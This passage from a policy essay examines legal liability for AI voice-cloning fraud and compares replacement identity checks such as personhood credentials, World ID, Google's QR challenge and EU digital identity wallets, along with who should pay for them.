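| AI LEAD Act | Careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Individuals and attorneys general | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |

Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act largely to protect musicians, but it covers everyone's voice. The claim belongs to the person whose voice was copied, but in both of Ruth's cases someone else bears the loss. Ruth bears it when the criminal imitates her son, and her bank bears it when he imitates her to the bank. A company that mostly serves audiobook publishers can also argue that unauthorised copying is not its tool's main purpose. The complaint against Speechify alleges a breach of the Act, but regulators may not accept that reading. The federal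 NO FAKES Act would have similar limits.

The FTC's proposal targeted fraud more directly. The agency banned impersonation of businesses and government bodies in 2024, and proposed to extend liability to anyone who supplied goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that others would use them for such fraud. According to the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), trade groups asked whether the rule would discourage useful products, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to holding companies liable for what they merely ought to have known. The firm did support banning the impersonation of individuals. In December 2024 the agency decided not to proceed with the supplier rule "at this time".

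The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* still listed the impersonation rule among current rulemakings in August 2026, but didn't specify which part was under review. The FTC can already pursue a company under its general power against unfair and deceptive practices, and Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice* asks it to do so. A specific rule would make it easier for the agency to obtain refunds and penalties, but Ruth couldn't use it to sue.

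U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is the bill that would help her most. It counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, which would remove the biggest obstacle to her claim. The bill requires her to identify a reasonable alternative design, and she could point to one with a consent check. A product could also be defective if it was unreasonably dangerous when somebody misused it in a foreseeable way. She would still have to prove which tool the criminal used and that its defect was a proximate cause of her loss.

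Her bank might recover nothing under the bill. One of its headings refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but the section that creates the right to sue lists individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. A court would have to decide whether a company can sue under it.

Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD bill, and PolicyRisk shows that two more senators joined them in March 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed only one as enacted by 16 June, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. AI LEAD and NO FAKES will both lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first. States could also act on their own. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, has rules similar to AI LEAD's on defective design and inadequate warnings.

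#### Section 230 and the limits on states

A developer might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability as the publisher of information somebody else provided. It could argue that the criminal typed the words and uploaded the recording. The Consumer Federation of America replies that a cloning service creates the audio and doesn't merely host it. That seems the better argument, since the voice deceived Ruth and the model produced it. But courts have not settled how the law applies to generative AI.

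The federal government has also tried to restrain the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Justin Brookman had opposed the moratorium on behalf of Consumer Reports in May (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025). In December President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't itself repeal Tennessee's statute. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

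### Who has been sued so far?

After the fake Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind it $6 million, and the phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. The regulator did not fine ElevenLabs, which reportedly suspended the account responsible.

People have had some success suing companies that copied their voices. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued Lovo for selling clones of their voices under other names. In July 2025 Judge Oetken let their claims under New York's privacy and consumer laws continue and dismissed several others. The case shows that a cloning company can face liability for its own conduct, but it does not settle whether the company must pay when a customer uses a clone to steal.

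### Five ways to design a rule

Legislators could remove the bar on claims for financial loss and leave the rest of negligence law alone. A company that took reasonable care would owe nothing, which seems fair. But Ruth would still have to prove which tool the criminal used and what a check would have achieved, and a small developer would have to guess what a court will consider reasonable several years later.

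Strict liability would make the company pay for fraud committed with its tool even if the company had been careful. This would avoid arguments about whether it had been careful enough and give it a reason to look for better safeguards, but it would also raise prices. If criminals use one clone in 5,000 to steal $20,000, a 73-cent clone would have to cost about $4.73. Many customers could afford that, but some would switch to a free model that doesn't check consent. A small company could also go bankrupt after one large fraud.

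A safe harbour would protect any company from liability if it adopts a stated list of safeguards. The list might include a consent sentence that changes each time, a record of who made each clone, and prompt closure of reported accounts. Small developers would then know which safeguards to adopt, and insurers would know which ones to ask about. But the list could go out of date, and companies would have no legal reason to do more than it requires. The AI LEAD Act avoids this by letting a court consider compliance with safety rules without treating it as a complete defence.

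A safe harbour also has to allow for unusual customers, such as the people with dyslexia Speechify was founded to help and the patient who can no longer speak. If the rules didn't accept a doctor's confirmation in place of a consent sentence, a company that served her would lose its legal protection, so it would have a reason to turn her away.

#### Sharing the loss

Lui and Miglionico propose that the creator of a deepfake, the software developer and the social media platform should each bear losses in proportion to their contribution. A developer would be liable in negligence if it failed to manage the risk of misuse, for example by not verifying consent. They also want developers to obtain a licence before releasing their software. They admit that it may be hard to work out each party's share, and that victims would face a heavy burden of proof.

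Their main example is a fake investment advertisement on a site like Facebook, where the platform can be found and can pay. Their analysis excludes WhatsApp and similar services, although the Fideuram fraud began there. Ruth's phone call involved no platform.

The hardest choice is who should cover the criminal's share. Suppose a court assigns 70% of the blame for Ruth's $20,000 loss to the criminal, 20% to the developer and 10% to a phone company. If each pays only its own share, Ruth gets $6,000, because nobody can find the criminal. If she can collect the full sum from either company, the developer may have to pay all $20,000 for a fifth of the blame, and a rule like that could ruin a small developer.

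Each party's share of the loss could depend on a score for its usual behaviour, as the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar has proposed. A party with a better safety record would bear a smaller share. A company that checks consent would then pay less than one that only asks users to tick a box. But a score needs reliable data, and anonymous developers won't supply any.

#### A levy and a fund

A compensation fund could compensate Ruth without her having to identify the tool. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau uses money from motor insurers to compensate people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers. Cloning companies could similarly pay into a fund through a levy on their sales. If victims lost $100 million a year and the companies' sales were $1 billion, a 10% levy would cover the losses. A flat rate would give a company no reason to improve its consent checks, so the fund could charge less to companies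 whose checks pass an independent test.

Ruth would still have to prove that the voice was a clone, but she can only say that it sounded like her son. A panicked parent might say the same of a human mimic. The fund could cover both kinds of fraud, which would be kinder and simpler, but then cloning companies would be paying for frauds that involved no AI. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams of all kinds in 2025, according to FTC figures that the Consumer Federation of America cites, and the cloning industry probably couldn't pay that much.

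| Design | Open-weight models | Small developers | Useful speech tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Covers a careless release, if the publisher can be found and can pay | Must guess what a court will expect | Little effect if courts weigh the benefits |
| Strict liability | Same difficulty in collecting | One large fraud could close the company | Higher prices |
| Safe harbour | A publisher can't check consent after a download | Clear, if the safeguards are cheap | Needs exceptions for patients who can't speak |
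| Shared liability | Somebody else may have to cover the publisher's share | May owe far more than its share of the blame | Cost depends on how courts divide the loss |
| Levy and fund | Free downloads bring in no money | Can rise with sales | A modest price increase |

Open-weight models are a problem for every design. A publisher with no income can't pay, and one who is anonymous or abroad may never appear in court. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this by letting a court treat whoever operates the system for others as the developer when a claimant can't hold the actual developer to account. A website that sells clones made with a free model would therefore have good reason to add its own consent check. A criminal who runs the same model on his laptop is also an operator under the bill, but that doesn't help Ruth, who couldn't find him.

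## Who should build and pay for the replacements?

Even if a court made the cloning company refund Ruth's $20,000, her bank would still need another way to recognise her. Most available replacements check what someone has instead of what they can do. Ruth might have a secret key stored in her phone, the phone itself, or a credential (a signed digital statement from an issuer such as a government). AI can copy her voice from a short recording, but it can't work out her secret key from anything she has said or written.

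To register a key, Ruth's phone creates a pair of linked numbers, keeps one secret and gives the other to the bank. When she signs in, the bank sends a new random number, the phone signs it with the secret number, and the bank checks the signature with the number it received at registration. As with a chip card, someone who records one exchange can't reuse it.

The weak point is replacing a lost phone. If Ruth loses hers, she will call the bank to register a new one, and if the bank recognises her by her voice, a criminal who has cloned it can make the same call. A key also doesn't protect her if she sends the money herself because she thinks her son is in trouble.

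| Old check | What the person holds instead | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAPTCHA | A personhood credential, or a phone the website can recognise | Whether a person or an AI agent is using it |
| Voiceprint | A key on a phone or security device | How to replace a lost device safely |
| Photographed document and selfie | A document with signed data, in a chip or a phone wallet | Whether the rightful holder is presenting it |
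| Writing style | A key that signs messages | Who chose the words, and who wrote anything unsigned |

### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is proof of personhood that someone can store on a phone and use on many websites. The design in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography. CAPTCHAs also relied on a task that machines couldn't do at the time. But banks and websites already depend on cryptography for almost everything else, so they would have much bigger problems if AI broke it.

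Suppose a state offers a credential to everyone with a tax number, and Ruth applies. The issuer has to confirm that she is a real person and that it hasn't already given her a credential. She may not have to appear in person, but the evidence should depend on something that happened offline. A passport would do, because getting one requires an offline process. The issuer should then keep as little information about her as it can.

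In one common design, Ruth's phone generates a secret number, *s*, and the issuer signs it without seeing it. When she joins an online forum, the phone computes a pseudonym

*n* = *F*(*s*, name of the forum),

where *F* is a formula that is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the forum that *n* comes from a secret the issuer signed, without revealing the secret or the signature.

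If Ruth tries to open a second account on the forum, her phone will produce the same *n*, and the forum can refuse. But the phone will produce a different *n* if she joins a dating site. The forum, the dating site and the issuer can't link the two accounts through the credential, even if they pool their records. They may still link them in other ways, such as through her browser or writing style.

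Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each limited to one credential per person. A single issuer would have too much power over people, and unlimited credentials would let one person pose as many. If a forum accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, nobody can legitimately get more than three accounts. A banned troll could then return only twice, rather than as often as they like.

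### Buying, stealing and lending a credential

The cryptography proves that somebody holds a valid credential, but the person it was issued to may have sold it, had it stolen or been forced to hand it over. Adler and colleagues also warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then give the account to a bot. They recommend expiry dates or regular checks that the original holder still has the credential. These measures make a stolen credential less useful, but someone who willingly sold theirs can come back for each check.

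A credential that people can buy may still deter spammers. Suppose one costs $30 on the black market and a website allows one account for each. A fake account then costs $30, about 6,000 times the price of a solved CAPTCHA, which is half a cent. But because websites can't link the credential's uses, a ban on one site doesn't carry over to the next. If the buyer uses it on 50 sites, each account costs 60 cents. That is still 120 times the price of a solved CAPTCHA and enough to stop most spam, but not someone who hopes to steal $20,000.

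Lending a credential to an AI agent is harder to judge, because website operators sometimes want users to do it. Adler and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could use credentials to confirm that each shopping agent acts for a real person, and suspend that person if the agent cheats. A dating site would probably object if a member signed up with a credential and then let an agent write their messages. The site couldn't detect this from the credential, so it would have to look for other signs, such as a member who is online at all hours.

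The issuer could also cheat by creating credentials for people who don't exist, so the researchers recommend outside audits. They ask governments, technologists and standards bodies to

- invest in developing and piloting personhood credentials, perhaps building on digital driving licences,
- decide which services should accept one in place of an identity document,
- reconsider how far to trust identity checks based on selfies,
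- measure how common fake accounts are, and
- agree on standards for AI agents that use the internet.

The third request needs no new technology, and it was good advice well before the ABN AMRO case came to court.

### World ID

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the best-known supplier of proof of personhood and was co-founded by Sam Altman. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises, and the company issues a World ID if it hasn't seen those irises before. It has also given its own cryptocurrency, WLD, to people who enrol.

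Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* reports that about 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, and cites a figure of roughly 1.1 million for North America. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026) reports that the company had planned to verify a billion people, so it had reached less than 2% of its goal. An American bank that required a World ID today would turn away nearly all of its customers.

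World announced new or expanded work with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta, Shopify and the investment firm VanEck that month. Much of it was still being planned or tested. DocuSign was testing whether World ID could confirm that a person is behind a digital signature, and Tinder was extending a Japanese pilot to the United States.

Axios describes three levels of World ID, based on a selfie, a government document or an Orb scan, and each company chooses the level it requires. A company that accepts a selfie relies on the kind of face check that criminals have learned to fool. World itself reserves the label "Proof of Human" for people who have visited an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

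In October 2026 World made its Zoom tool generally available to Zoom's business customers. Torpey (2026) explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that the tool compares the Orb's photograph with a live selfie and frames from the call. This should stop a criminal from enrolling with his own face and then joining the call with a finance director's. But the badge stays on the Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days, by which time it is weak evidence of who is on a call.

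World also launched tools for banks that month that combine liveness tests, cryptographic credentials and checks on AI agents, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). Torpey notes that World had not named any bank as a customer.

#### Regulators and resellers

Several authorities have objected to how World enrols people. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning because collecting face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data, and that October the Philippine privacy regulator told it to stop. Both found that giving people cryptocurrency had undermined their consent. Torpey also lists action by Spain, Portugal and Indonesia, though Adler and colleagues mention that some governments have lifted their restrictions.

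The payments also weaken the credential. Someone who enrols for the money may have no use for a World ID and so be willing to sell it. In May 2023 the news site CoinDesk reported that people in China were buying World credentials for as little as $30, and in 2024 Singapore's police investigated seven people over a trade in Worldcoin accounts and tokens. Neither case is evidence of how many of the 17.9 million credentials have been sold.

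World has since added Face Auth, which compares a selfie with the Orb photograph stored on the user's phone. Someone who buys an account would therefore also need the seller's face. But the seller could take the selfie for the buyer, or the buyer could try a deepfake, so the system still depends partly on a liveness test.

### Google's QR code and hand gestures

In April 2026 Google announced a new challenge for websites that suspect a visitor is a bot. *Instead of picture puzzles* (heise online) reports that the site shows a QR code, which the visitor scans with a smartphone to prove that a person is present. Zhen (2026) writes in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* that the challenge should make automated fraud "economically unviable", which is the right standard for such a check.

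Any program can read a QR code, so scanning one proves little unless Google also recognises the phone. The challenge reportedly depends on Google Play Services, background software that comes with most Android phones. If so, the challenge's strength would depend on the price of phones and the number of challenges Google lets each one pass. A criminal who buys a used phone for $50 would pay one cent per pass if Google blocks the phone after 5,000 passes, and a dollar per pass if Google blocks it after 50.

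A criminal could also send a picture of the code to a paid worker with a phone, as CAPTCHA-solving services already do with puzzles. Google could prevent this by checking that the phone is near the computer, for example over Bluetooth. A low limit on how many times each phone can pass would make the workers more expensive, but it might also block a family or library that shares one phone.

A personhood credential hides its holder's activity from the issuer, whereas a system that recognises phones may let Google see which sites someone visits. It also gives Google a say in which phones count. Some people deliberately use Android without Google's software, and they could be locked out of ordinary websites. iPhones don't have Play Services either, so Google needs another way to recognise them. These decisions would affect many people, since Google's fraud system protects over 14 million domains,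 according to Zhen.

In June 2026 Google was also reportedly testing a challenge based on hand gestures, a return to testing what a person can do. If a camera reads the gesture, an attacker can try to inject a generated video of a hand, much as he would inject one of a face. The challenge may work for a while, especially if the gesture changes each time, but it will probably need replacing too.

### Governments miss the deadline

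European governments are building something more ambitious, a digital identity wallet that EU law requires every member state to offer by 24 December 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds signed versions of documents such as identity cards and driving licences. It could fix the weakness behind the 47 accounts at ABN AMRO, because a photograph of somebody's passport would not be enough to set up a wallet.

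Almost all EU countries will be late in delivering their digital identity wallets. In early 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency found that no wallet had been deployed or certified, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. When wallet makers tested their products against each other in late 2025, 74% of the tests succeeded, but only 44% succeeded against the official reference software. By September 2026, three of the 27 countries had delivered a wallet, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026).

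On 2 December Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said that practically no country would meet the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that the European Commission was still working on certification requirements. Ozols may not have counted the three early wallets because they were incomplete. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker run by the technology vendor iGrant.io, lists Denmark's wallet as "Live / Pending" because it lacks some required functions. In late October the tracker counted three wallets in production across 37 jurisdictions, eight in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots.

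Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027. To set up the identity function, a user needs an identity card or residence permit with a working chip and must know its PIN. After that she needs only her phone and a six-digit code. The German government's *Frequently asked questions* page on the wallet explains that a bank can check the signature on her details without contacting the issuer, so the issuer doesn't learn where she uses them.

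Public authorities must accept the wallet when they need to identify someone, and so must private companies that are legally required to identify customers, such as banks and mobile phone operators. This requirement avoids the long delay over chip cards in the United States, where banks and shops kept each other waiting. But according to the German page, the law on liability is still unsettled. If a criminal opens an account with a stolen wallet, it may not be clear who has to pay.

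The first version of the wallet won't do everything a personhood credential does. A user can prove that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth, but the option to sign in with a pseudonym will come later. Until then, an online forum can't use the wallet to give each person one anonymous account.

Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallets could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). The German government replies that users' data stays on their phones and that nobody can follow their activity centrally. That reply describes the design, and the groups can reasonably ask for proof that each of the 27 systems follows it.

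Mobile driving licences are another way to get signed documents onto phones. They would be especially useful in the United States, where most plastic licences have no chip. More than a dozen states now issue mobile licences. The European Commission decided in 2025 to fund another round of pilots, partly to put driving licences into the wallets and partly because several countries were running late, according to its *Letter to member states regarding funding calls 2025* (2025).

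### Can a company sell the remedy it owes?

Sam Altman leads OpenAI, which makes AI systems, and co-founded another company that helps people prove they are human. McNeill and Tucker (2025), in *Sam Altman's World*, accuse him of "selling our own humanity back to us". Torpey makes a similar point using OpenAI's video app Sora 2, whose feed quickly filled with realistic fake videos of Altman.

Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, said in Fortune that users know neither the company nor Altman ever needs to receive their pictures, citing the project's open-source code. That answers a worry about privacy, but not the charge that Altman profits from both sides.

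Sam Altman has better replies to the charge that OpenAI created demand for World ID. Worldcoin was publicly known by 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so its founders didn't invent it to exploit a panic about chatbots. OpenAI also held back its voice-cloning tool for more than two years, which it had little reason to do if it wanted to create that demand. And World has not been very lucrative. Its token had fallen about 95% from its peak by October 2026, and its parent company was laying off staff in June.

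But a conflict of interest doesn't require a bad motive. World ID becomes more valuable as deepfakes become more convincing, and Altman gains from that even if he regrets it. Some of World's early customers also stand to gain. Bain Capital and Pantera Capital were among the first partners for the Zoom tool, and both Pantera and Bain's cryptocurrency arm have bought World's tokens. So their decision to try the product is weaker evidence of its merits than the same decision by a bank with no stake in it.

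Google is in a similar position. It sells AI models that solve picture puzzles and clone voices, and also sells bot protection to websites. It bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, so it didn't create this problem to sell the solution either. Zhen says that existing reCAPTCHA customers get the new platform at the same price. That is a fair answer for now, though websites that come to depend on the system will have little protection if Google raises the price later.

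*Personhood credentials* also has conflicts of interest, because three of its authors worked at OpenAI, one at Microsoft and one at a16z crypto, an investor in World. But it doesn't recommend any particular system, and it warns that tying a credential to a cryptocurrency can complicate the issuer's incentives.

If a developer owes someone a replacement check, it can supply the check itself, but it shouldn't charge that person for it. In the same way, a factory that has polluted a town's wells and owes the residents clean water can't meet that duty by selling them bottled water at a profit. It could build a treatment plant, and it may be the best company to do so, as long as the residents don't pay for it. Hyundai and Kia did something similar when they agreed to fit ignition protectors in affected cars for free.

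Control is a bigger worry than price. A company that controls a credential might run it well for years and then threaten to withdraw it from a user who criticises the company. It could also change the terms or decide which websites may use the credential. McNeill and Tucker point out that World can change its products and policies without notice and, subject to the law, may pass the data it has collected to a new owner if it merges.

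Open-source code helps outsiders find flaws but gives them no say in decisions, so some of the protection would have to come from outside the company. Websites could accept credentials from at least two unrelated issuers, so that people can leave one without losing their accounts. An independent auditor could check what data the issuer keeps, and users could appeal to a third party if the issuer refuses them a credential or cancels it. The banknote detector is an encouraging precedent, because manufacturers put it in their products while the central banks kept control of it.

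OpenAI also couldn't claim World ID as its own contribution, because OpenAI and World are separate companies and World's money has come from elsewhere. PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) describes World's latest funding, which Torpey identifies as a token sale led by Pantera. If OpenAI owes the public a replacement for a check that its models defeated, Pantera's paying for some Orbs doesn't fulfill that obligation.

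### Who would be left out?

Voice checks are open to more people than most of these replacements, because anyone who can speak on a telephone can use them. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that around 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Refugees may find it especially hard to get a credential or keep one when they move.

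Germany's wallet needs an iPhone or an Android phone, and for now its identity function also needs an internet connection. A carer can't yet use it to act for someone else, though the government is working on a way to allow this. A foreign EU citizen living in Germany has to identify herself with her own country's wallet, so she may have to wait if that country is late in providing one.

World ID has different gaps. Some eye conditions make irises hard to scan. World said in April that it would put most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles within about ten minutes of an Orb, but someone in a rural area may live hours from one. Google's QR code requires the visitor to have a smartphone and point it at a screen, which may be difficult for a blind person or someone with a tremor. A hand gesture would be harder for the person with a tremor and impossible for someone who can't use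 their hands.

The alternatives need as much care as the new check, because criminals will use whichever route is weakest. German rules require organisations that accept the wallet to offer another way to prove identity. If a bank also accepts a photographed passport and a selfie, or a voice check, a criminal will ignore the wallet and upload the pictures or clone a voice.

A better alternative is to let the customer take her physical document to a branch or post office, or to send staff to her if she can't travel. Suppose 3% of a bank's million customers can't use a digital wallet and each appointment costs the bank $25. Seeing all 30,000 would cost $750,000, far more than sending them a link. But that is a one-off cost of 75 cents per customer across the whole bank, and it serves people who might otherwise lose access to their own money.

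Websites that only want to keep out bots could be less strict. Adler and colleagues note that credentials are less likely to exclude people if they unlock extra features and aren't required for the basic service. A newspaper could let anyone read its articles but require a credential to vote in its polls. Someone without documents would still be unable to vote, so an issuer might also accept a statement from a charity or a doctor who knows her. That would make cheating a little easier, which seems acceptable for a newspaper poll but perhaps not for a bank account.

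### Developers, relying parties or taxpayers?

The suppliers raise money in different ways. The German government has decided that the public sector will pay to develop the wallet and its infrastructure, and has allocated €79.3 million through 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Germany's EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe's implementation gap*. That is about 95 cents per resident. World's parent company plans to charge relying parties, the apps and services that use World ID, as McNeill and Tucker report. Google's customers are also relying parties.

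Making developers pay has less support in practice. Adler and colleagues call on governments, technologists and standards bodies to invest, but their summary doesn't divide the cost among them. Developers could pay through a levy like the one that might compensate victims, with the money funding new checks instead.

| Who pays | Who proposes or plans it | Main attraction | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
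| Taxpayers | The German government, for its wallet | Free to use, including for small websites | Banks save on fraud at the public's expense |
| Relying parties | World's parent company, through fees | Those who choose a check pay for it | Small websites may not afford it, and companies may pass on the cost |
| Developers | Adler and colleagues ask technologists in general to invest | Those who weaken checks help to replace them | Open-weight publishers may have no income, and funders may want control |

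Banks can afford per-person fees more easily than forums can. If a check costs ten cents per person, a bank with 200,000 customers pays $20,000, which is as much as it could lose to fraud on a single account. A volunteer-run forum of the same size would pay the same and might have to close. To avoid the fee, it would probably go back to a cheap CAPTCHA, and its members would put up with the bots.

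Taxpayers have the strongest reason to fund basic identity credentials. Governments already issue passports and keep the records behind them, and nearly everyone needs to prove who they are at some point. Public funding also lets a bank, a charity and a forum check a credential on the same terms. But banks get a better check without paying to develop it. A government could recover some of the development cost by charging a fee only to large organizations that rely on the credentials.

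Developers are better placed to pay for what a public wallet doesn't cover. They could fund a second personhood issuer for people who don't trust their government, or in-person appointments for people without a phone. The money should go through an independent body so that a company can't use it to promote its own credential. Developers shouldn't pay for everything, though, because a bank that pays nothing towards its new check has little reason to choose it carefully, or to stop using it once AI can defeat it too.
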